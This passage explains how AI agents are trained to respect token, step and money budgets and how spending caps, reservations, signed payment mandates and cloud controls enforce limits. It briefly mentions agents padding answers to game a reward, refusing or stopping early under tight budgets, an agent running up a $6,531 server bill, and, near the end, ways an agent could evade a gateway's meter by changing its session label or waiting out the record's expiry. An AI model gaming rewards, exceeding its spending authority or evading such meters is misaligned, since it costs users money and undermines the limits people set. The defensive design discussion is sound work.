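In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions with at most five searches. At first, the agents saw a count of their used and remaining searches before each turn. The researchers also prompted them to judge whether they had enough information and whether another search was worthwhile. The researchers gradually reduced the budget from five searches to one. They then removed the count and these instructions, so the agents were told only their total budget, at the start.

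With five searches, the agent built on Qwen2.5-7B answered 43% of questions correctly across seven question sets, compared with 40% for the best of the other trained agents. It also gained slightly from budgets larger than any it had trained on, with accuracy on one question set rising from about 40% with five searches to about 42% with eight.

These agents could not search once the budget was gone, so the experiment tests how well they used the budget, not whether they obeyed it. The limit was also loose. A version built on Llama could make five searches per question on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need several facts, but its figures suggest it made only about 1.1.

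Lamb and colleagues let their agents exceed their budgets but always showed them the total and the amount left. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters in AppWorld, a simulation in which an agent does everyday tasks by writing code that operates apps. They trained separate agents for limits on steps, tool calls and tokens, but each agent had to handle budgets of many sizes. They also trained agents to navigate a simple grid world.

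Before this training, the 9-billion-parameter model completed 37% of the AppWorld tasks within a limit of 36 steps, and the smaller model completed 19%. Training with the better budget rewards raised the share of tasks completed within budget and the share of runs that stayed within budget.

Some of the improvement came from agents doing more in each step. One step can contain several tool calls, and the prompt advised every agent to combine them. With a limit of 10 steps, three of the trained agents made about 1.9 calls per step, and with 32 steps they made 1.5 or 1.6. An agent trained only on success, whose reward had never improved from combining calls, made about one call per step at every limit.

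### How the reward shapes behaviour

Small differences between the rewards in these experiments can lead an agent to learn very different habits. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The limit is 1,000 tokens and success is worth 1. The first reward deducts 0.0005 for every token. The second deducts 0.5 if the agent exceeds the limit. The third adds up to 0.5 for a correct answer within the limit, in proportion to the share of the budget used.

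| What the agent does (illustration) | Charge per token | Penalty above the limit | Bonus for using the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task: gives up after 100 tokens | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard task: uses 1,000 tokens, with a 30% chance of success | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Easy task: succeeds after 400 tokens and stops | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Easy task: succeeds after 400 tokens, then pads to 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

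With a penalty per token, the agent does better by giving up on the hard task. Giving up makes sense if 1,000 tokens are worth half a success to the owner, but not if they are worth almost nothing. The penalty should match the tokens' shadow price, which is their value in their best alternative use.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *LACONIC* that a penalty on every token can drive a model towards extremely short answers. But this doesn't always happen. One of the better rewards Lamb and colleagues tested had a penalty that reaches 0.5 at the limit, like the one in the table. The risk depends on how likely the extra tokens are to bring success. At that penalty rate, using the other 900 tokens is worthwhile if the chance is at least 45%, as it may be for many ordinary tasks.

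If the reward penalises an agent only for exceeding its token limit, the agent has no reason to save tokens below that limit, because stopping at 400 earns the same as padding to 1,000. This does no harm if leftover tokens have no value. When Sun and colleagues removed the part of their reward that favoured unused searches, one agent's searches per question rose from about 1.1 to about 1.5, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 34.8%.

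The full reward gives more weight to saving searches on questions the agent usually gets right. If six of eight attempts at a question succeed, saving searches counts three times as much as if only two do. The agent therefore has little incentive to save them on hard questions. With the weight fixed at its maximum, accuracy was 35.4%.

If an agent gets a bonus for using its budget, padding brings the highest reward on an easy task. BudgetThinker's reward includes a small bonus of this kind, even though the worked examples discouraged padding. An answer that uses half its budget scores about 0.04 less, out of a maximum of 1, than an equally correct answer that uses all of it. An answer that goes a quarter over budget loses the whole length reward of 0.15.

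### Comparing rewards on the same tasks

Lamb and colleagues compared ten budget rewards. For each budget, they measured how far each agent's rate of success within budget fell below the best agent's. The table gives the average gap for six of the rewards.

| Reward | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Success, minus an adjustable penalty for any overrun and another that grows with its size | 2.9 |
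| Success counts only within the limit | 3.3 |
| Success, minus a charge that starts with the first unit | 3.8 |
| Success counts only within the limit, and any overrun scores −1 | 6.0 |
| Training runs stop at the limit | 7.6 |
| Success, minus a penalty that grows with the size of the overrun | 14.0 |

Agents trained with a score of −1 for any overrun generally stayed within budget more often than agents trained with other rewards. But under this scoring, failing within budget ranks above any result over budget, and Lamb and colleagues suggest that this made agents hesitate near the limit. Developers may have to choose between more completed tasks and fewer overruns.

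Stopping training runs at the limit did worse than letting them finish and giving them no reward. An agent that never goes past the limit in training can't learn from what happens there. The weakest reward penalized small overruns too little, since an agent that succeeded at 10% over budget still scored 0.95.

Combining two penalties helps because the training method compares eight attempts at the same task. If all eight exceed the budget, a flat penalty lowers their scores equally and doesn't distinguish between them, while a penalty that grows with the overrun still favours attempts with smaller overruns. If some attempts stay just within budget and others go just over, the flat penalty separates them more clearly than the growing one does.

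Most of these results come from one training run per reward. When the researchers trained with the weakest reward three times, success rates differed between runs by about ten points at some budgets, so the ranking of the top few rewards could be due to chance.

Companies use similar rewards to train larger models. According to Lamb and colleagues, Kimi K3's developers use the −1 rule, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's developers penalize use from the start.

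### Adjusting the penalty during training

A developer who sets a fixed penalty has to guess how large it should be. In Lagrangian training, the program adjusts it by the method described in the section on theory. In *LACONIC*, the model's reward for each answer is

task reward − λ × max(0, (length − *B*)/*B*),

where *B* is the token budget. After each batch of answers, the program updates the penalty rate λ by the rule

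new λ = old λ + η × (average length/*B* − 1),

where η sets the size of the adjustment and λ has to stay between zero and a cap. Suppose *B* is 2,000 and η is 0.1. If the latest answers average 3,000 tokens, λ rises by 0.05. If they average 1,500, it falls by 0.025. If the average stays below the budget, λ eventually reaches zero and the model trains on correctness alone.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained a small maths model this way with a budget of 2,000 tokens. Across four test sets, the average length of its answers fell by 52%, from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, while its accuracy fell only from 51.1% to 50.3%. Its answers averaged 1,556 tokens on MATH but 3,976 on the harder AIME problems, nearly twice the budget.

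The rule applies only to the average answer length, so short answers to easy problems can offset long answers to hard ones. Liu, Zhao and colleagues intended this, because it lets the model use more tokens on the problems that need them. The rule suits a company that pays one monthly bill for thousands of answers, but not a user who is limited to 2,000 tokens for a single answer.

Even the average can exceed the budget after training, as it did in these tests. The program stops adjusting λ when training ends, so it cannot correct the model if the new problems are harder. Training also cut answers off at about 4,000 tokens, while the tests allowed about 32,000. The cap on λ prevents a long correct answer from scoring below a short wrong one, but it can also stop the penalty from rising while the average is still too high.

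Lamb and colleagues use the same idea to limit how often an agent overspends. Their program keeps a separate λ for each budget and raises it when more than 5% of runs at that budget go over. This comes closer to what a user with a fixed limit wants, but even an agent that met the target exactly would overspend on one run in 20. Because λ is capped, the agent may not meet even that target. They conclude that a strict budget still requires a cutoff.

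### New tasks and other resources

What agents learn about keeping to a budget carries over best to new budget sizes. Lamb and colleagues trained the larger model on limits of 10 to 29 steps and tested it on limits of 4 to 36. In these tests, the versions trained with the better rewards still outperformed the untrained model and the version trained on success alone. They also did so on harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps and on ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks involving email and calendars.

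The ASTRA test covered a new subject, but the agent still wrote Python code, had a limit on steps and received the same advice about combining calls. The result is good evidence that the habit carries over to a different subject, but not that it would continue if the way the agent acts changed.

Models can become much less precise at keeping to a budget when the kind of question changes. L1-Exact's average length was off target by about 3% in maths, 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge. More training cut the last two figures to 11% and 24%. The largest errors came when the prompt asked for long reasoning on questions that mostly didn't need it. In BAGEN, forecasting skill also transferred poorly between tasks.

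There is less evidence about transfer between resources. An agent that has learned to save steps by putting five tool calls into one step still uses five calls, so this habit would not help it under a limit on calls. Lamb and colleagues trained a separate agent for each resource and left managing several at once to future work. These researchers trained only small models, with at most 9 billion parameters, so larger ones might transfer the skill better or need less training.

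Money is harder to train for because prices and the quality of services change. Partly for this reason, Liu, Tian and colleagues built INTENT to plan during the run. They argue that training ties what an agent knows about a tool to a fixed description, while the tool's reliability becomes clear only in use. An agent that sees its balance after every call could still notice that a tool has become expensive. But in the experiments by Lamb and colleagues, each step always used one step of the budget, so their agents never had to adapt to a price change.

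## Enforcing a limit from outside the agent

Even well-trained agents exceed their budgets on some runs, so a strict budget needs a program outside the agent that can block further use. For agents built on its Claude models, Anthropic offers an advisory task budget, which shows the model a countdown of tokens, and an enforced session budget in dollars.

### A countdown for the model

A task budget counts everything the model generates, including its thinking and tool calls, and any new tool output it receives. In Anthropic's 100,000-token example described earlier, the model checks a software project for security problems over three turns.

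| Turn | Tokens the harness sends | Tokens counted | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 20 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | About 7,800 | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| 3 | About 13,000 | 7,200 | 81,000 |

The three turns use only 19,000 tokens of the budget, because it doesn't count resent text again.

The count can go wrong when the harness replaces the history with a summary, because the platform then has no record of earlier use. If the model has used 90,000 of 128,000 tokens, the developer has to pass on the remaining 38,000, or the countdown starts again at 128,000. But if the developer lowers the figure while still resending the full history, the countdown falls too fast and the model finishes early.

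If its task budget is far too small, a model may also refuse the job, attempt a much smaller part of it, or stop early with a partial result. Anthropic's example is a coding job that would take hours, given a budget of 20,000 tokens, the smallest it accepts. Refusing can be sensible, since half a repair may be worse than none, but a user who doesn't know about the budget sees only an unexplained refusal. Anthropic advises developers to measure token use on a sample of tasks without a budget, then start with a budget that would have covered 99% of them.

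### A cap that pauses the run

Avilla demonstrates a session budget by capping an agent's spending at 10 cents and asking it for a report on companies that sell software-monitoring tools. The agent ran ten web searches, and the platform paused it after about 14 seconds of work. The total reached 12 cents because the platform checks it only between requests to the model.

The agent had not written any of the report by then, so a user with only 10 cents to spend would have got nothing. But the platform kept the agent's files and conversation, so when Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent continued from where it had stopped and finished the report at a total cost of $1.83.

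Avilla describes a cap that counts only the cost of model tokens. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the cap also counts web searches at 1 cent each and running time at 8 cents an hour. At those rates, the ten searches alone would use up a 10-cent cap. The platform calculates all costs at list prices, so a customer with a discount reaches the cap before paying that much.

Developers can add a budget to a session only when they create the session. They can raise or lower the budget later, but the new limit must be higher than the amount already spent.

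### Several agents spending at once

All the agents in a session share one budget, and each may have a request under way when the total reaches the cap. Suppose the cap is $10 and the agents have spent $9.50. Eight subagents check the balance at the same moment, see 50 cents left, and each send a request that turns out to cost $1. The total reaches $17.50.

A program can prevent this by reserving the most that a request could cost before sending it. It approves a request only if

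spent + reserved + maximum cost of the new request ≤ cap.

If each request could cost up to $1, the first subagent would take the total to $10.50, so the program refuses it and the other seven. With a cap of $12, it would let two start. SEC Rule 15c3-5 has a similar effect when a broker's check includes outstanding orders. The program has to check the total and reserve the money in a single step, or two subagents could both pass the check before either reserved anything.

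The program can estimate the maximum cost because it can count the tokens in the prompt and limit the length of the response. At the GPT-5 prices used earlier, a prompt of 20,000 tokens costs 2.5 cents and a response limited to 8,000 tokens costs at most 8 cents, so the program reserves 10.5 cents. If the response is only 1,000 tokens, the request costs 3.5 cents and the program releases the other 7.

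In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested several rules on three concurrent subagents. Each had one call to make to Claude Haiku 4.5, and each call cost 23 small units of money.

| Rule | Cap | Calls made | Total spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the balance, reserve nothing | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Reserve 31 units before each call | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Divide the budget equally in advance | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
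| Divide the budget equally in advance | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The runs were nearly identical, so the 30 repetitions confirm how the error happens but not how often in practice. However, Khan found the same pattern in 11 entries of a catalogue of budget problems that developers had reported publicly.

Reserving money also leaves part of the budget unused. A cap of 60 covers two calls, but the program allowed only one because two reservations would have totaled 62. The first call left 37 units, enough for another reservation, so the second subagent could have run if it had waited for the first to finish. When Khan divided the 60 units in advance, each subagent received 20, less than the 31 it needed to reserve, so none could start.

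If cost estimates are too high, the program can refuse tasks that the budget would have covered. Khan's default method reserved about six times the actual cost on average. In a trial with an existing agent framework, it had a 5-cent cap for 40 tasks, and it completed 22 and refused 18 with almost a cent left over. The average task cost less than 0.2 cents, but the program reserved about 1 cent for each. Counting tokens more exactly brought reservations close to the actual cost but added one to two seconds to each call. Reservations can still be too small for reasoning models, because some providers charge for hidden reasoning that the limit on the response does not cover.

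### When a reply gets lost

A program has to decide what to do with a reservation if it never hears whether the purchase went through. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a budget of two payments, one for each of two agents:

1. Agent B makes its payment.
2. Agent A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controlling program assumes that A has failed and returns A's unused payment to the budget.
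4. B uses it to make another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through late, so the agents have made three payments on a budget of two.

In Zhu and Wang's solution, the program keeps the reservation until it has proof that the payment either went through or no longer can. If proof never arrives, the program writes off the money and no agent can spend it again. This prevents agents from spending the same money twice, but they may lose access to money that nobody spent. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, the system similarly charges the full amount reserved if the outcome of an operation is unclear and there is no better measurement.

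### Dividing a budget among subagents

In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) propose giving each agent a contract with limits on several resources, such as 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5. The contract also specifies the agent's inputs, the required output, the tools it may use, the time allowed and what counts as success. A monitoring program ends the contract when the agent reaches any one limit, even if it has plenty of the other resources left.

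An agent can give contracts to subagents, but for each resource their budgets must satisfy

*R*₁ + … + *R*ₙ ≤ *R*_parent.

An agent with 100,000 tokens and 20 web searches could give three subagents 30,000 tokens and six searches each, keeping 10,000 tokens and two searches for its own work and for surprises. Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10% to 15%, and any amount a subagent hasn't used returns to the shared pool when it finishes.

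The same rule applies when subagents divide their budgets further. In the earlier example of five levels of subagents with separate $10 limits, the job could cost $3,640. If every subagent's budget came out of its parent's, the budget for the whole job would be $10.

Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, uses a shared budget instead of separate allowances. According to Docker's *Budget*, agents assigned to the same named budget draw on one total, so starting more of them does not raise the limit. Sharing wastes less money when nobody knows which subagent will need the most, but unlike separate allowances, it lets one subagent use up the whole budget before the others start.

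The arithmetic has to handle mistaken input too. *Concordat* (2026), another system for running agents, subtracts a subagent's allowance from its parent's. An early version accepted negative allowances, so a parent with $10 that gave a subagent minus $5 would end up with $15. The developers fixed this in the next version.

### Tests of Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan ran four experiments with small Gemini models from 2025. In one experiment, an agent wrote programs for 70 problems while a second agent tested them and asked for corrections. Under a contract, the pair had 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and could see how much they had used. Without the contract, they had up to six rounds, no token limit and no usage figures.

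Average use fell by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The pair solved 37 problems with a contract and 42 without. That difference could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of quality. The token cap probably saved little, because the average run under a contract used only 7% of it. The drop more likely came from the limit on rounds or the usage figures, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

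In another experiment, a program divided a budget among three agents that researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics. The agents' budgets never added up to more than the total, as expected, since the program checked the sum before handing them out. One agent used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it. Ye and Tan acknowledge that their monitor measures a model call's usage only afterwards, so one large call can exceed a limit. Their rule controls only how much a parent hands out, so controlling each call would still require a reservation.

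The other two experiments were smaller. In 24 tasks that involved writing messages during a crisis, agents with contracts used 23% fewer tokens for similar quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it.

On 50 logic puzzles, a model with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70%, while one with 90 seconds and moderate reasoning solved 86%. The first timed out on 26% of the puzzles and the second on 10%. If timeouts counted as failures, they account for most of the failures in both settings.

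### Servers and other costs outside the model

A cap on model calls doesn't limit what an agent buys with the access its user has given it. The DN42 agent ran up most of its $6,531 bill by renting servers, and it could have done so with very few tokens. Charges for the servers would also have continued after a token cap had stopped the agent. To limit such costs, the user needs a control on the cloud account.

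These controls often react slowly, like the billing alerts described earlier. AWS updates its budget data up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. AWS's *Configuring budget actions* describes how a budget can not only send alerts but also trigger a block on new resources or an action on particular servers. A block on new resources would suit an agent that keeps creating duplicates, because a list of particular servers might not include the ones it rents later.

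Google introduced faster caps in July 2026. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, says that caps on AI services take effect within minutes. At the runaway accounting agent's rate of spending, even five minutes would have cost the company more than $4,000.

Each cap applies to one service in one project for a calendar month. Google Cloud lists four services that can have a cap, two for AI models and two for running developers' code. When spending reaches the cap, Google blocks new use of that service, but ordinary rented servers and storage keep running and adding to the bill. An agent could therefore reach its AI cap and leave expensive servers running. Google advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they can afford, because they must pay for any overrun.

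A user can avoid part of this problem by restricting what the agent can buy. An account that can rent only one small server has a predictable maximum cost, even if billing data arrives a day late.

### Payment cards and signed mandates

The payment method a shopping agent uses can carry its own limit. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes Link, a digital wallet that gives an agent a single-use card restricted by amount, currency and merchant. The user has to approve each request before the agent receives the card details. A mistaken purchase then costs at most the amount on the card. Stripe has also connected the wallet to Muse, Meta's personal agent.

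Approving each purchase is inconvenient if the agent has to act while the user is asleep. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, lets a user sign the conditions in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of someone who wants two concert tickets near the stage for at most $1,000. In outline, the purchase works as follows:

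1. The agent writes down the conditions, and the user reviews and approves them on a trusted screen that does not depend on a language model. The result is an open mandate, a signed permission that does not yet name a particular order.
2. When tickets go on sale, the agent prepares an order and the merchant signs it. The agent then signs a closed mandate for that exact order.
3. The merchant checks the order against the user's conditions, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the payment. If the tickets cost $1,100, it refuses to supply them.

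AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary program code to carry out these checks, even if a merchant otherwise uses a language model to handle orders. An agent therefore can't get past the limit by persuasion, which is how Anthropic's employees got discounts from Claudius.

A limit on each payment, like a limit on each bet, doesn't limit the total. AP2's *Payment Mandate* therefore includes an optional budget for repeated purchases, with the rule

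earlier payments + new payment ≤ budget.

If an agent has spent $850 of a $1,000 budget, the company checking its payments must refuse another $200. The signed mandate can't store a running total, so the company has to record every payment made under it.

AP2 defines the limit on a single payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50, which looks like dollars. A program that mistook cents for dollars would let the agent spend a hundred times too much.

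Mandates and cards can restrict the amount, the seller and the date, but they would not have made Claudius's tungsten cubes a sensible purchase.

### Stopping, pausing or warning

Stopping an agent at its limit can do more harm than letting it finish. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database table and deletes each old record after copying it. If it reaches its cap after 6,000 records, the new table holds 6,000 customers and the old one still holds 4,000. Software that reads only one table will miss thousands of customers.

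| At the limit | Further spending | The half-moved records |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for good | None, once work in progress ends | Someone has to repair them or start a new run |
| Pause | None, until a person raises the cap | They stay divided until then |
| Warn | No fixed limit | The agent can finish the move |

Docker's budgets end a run permanently and report which limit it reached. To raise the limit, the user has to edit the agent's settings, so nobody can extend a run by clicking "continue". This design suits tests and experiments, where losing a run does little harm.

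A pause is better for work that someone may want to complete. When a session pauses at Anthropic's session budget, it keeps the agent's files and conversation and still accepts the results of tool calls that were already under way. But this doesn't repair an outside database. If the agent reaches its cap at midnight and nobody raises it until nine, the customer records stay divided all night. The platform can notify another program when a session pauses, but this helps only if that program or a person then acts.

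A warning avoids the interruption but only helps if someone responds to it. Knight Capital's staff, for example, did not act on the emails about their router. Task budgets leave the decision to the model, which may go over budget if stopping an action partway would be more disruptive than finishing it. This could save the customer records if the model judges the disruption correctly, but it gives the user no firm limit on the cost.

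Developers can make interruptions safer by grouping changes into a database transaction, which the database applies completely or not at all. If the agent stops halfway, the database restores the old records. The database cannot undo an email or a payment that the agent has already sent.

Where the database can't undo the work by itself, the agent needs a reserve for doing so. A program outside the agent could allow the next step only if

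money left ≥ cost of the next step + cost of undoing the work afterwards.

Suppose the agent has $2.00 left and moving the next batch of records costs 60 cents. Undoing all the work after that batch would cost 90 cents, so the agent needs $1.50 and the program allows the batch. The agent then has $1.40 left. Another batch would also cost 60 cents and would raise the cost of undoing everything to $1.20. The total of $1.80 is more than the agent has, so the program refuses the batch, and the agent can still afford to restore the old records. Barrier functions similarly keep a robot from using the charge it needs to get home.

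The rule depends on the cost estimates, just as a robot's rule depends on its model of the battery. It also requires the program to reserve this money only for undoing the work. If finishing the move would be cheaper than undoing it, the program can reserve enough to finish instead.

People waiting for a result also need to know if the agent stopped because of its budget, since a partial report could otherwise look like a complete one. In Claude Tag, Anthropic's product for giving Claude work in message threads, the agent tells the requester that it couldn't finish, and the requester can ask an administrator for a higher limit.

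### Where to keep the meter

Agents have sometimes tried to get around limits, so they shouldn't be able to alter the meter that tracks their use. In Zhu and Wang's design, an agent can ask to spend money but can't create credit, record a payment as complete or give itself a refund. Every protected action has to pass through a separate program that checks the reservation.

Details of the setup can undermine this separation. LiteLLM makes a gateway, a program that passes agents' requests to model providers and can refuse them. In LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets*, the gateway adds up spending under a session label sent with each request. An agent that could choose its own label could get a new allowance by changing it. The gateway's record of spending also expires after an hour by default, so an agent that waits long enough could start again from zero, even if it isn't trying to evade the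 limit.

A cap on one session doesn't limit the number of sessions. When a developer schedules an agent to run repeatedly on Anthropic's platform, each run gets its own cap, so an agent that starts every hour with a $20 cap could spend about $480 a day. The owner needs a second limit on the whole account, and the agent's password or key should not allow it to change either limit.
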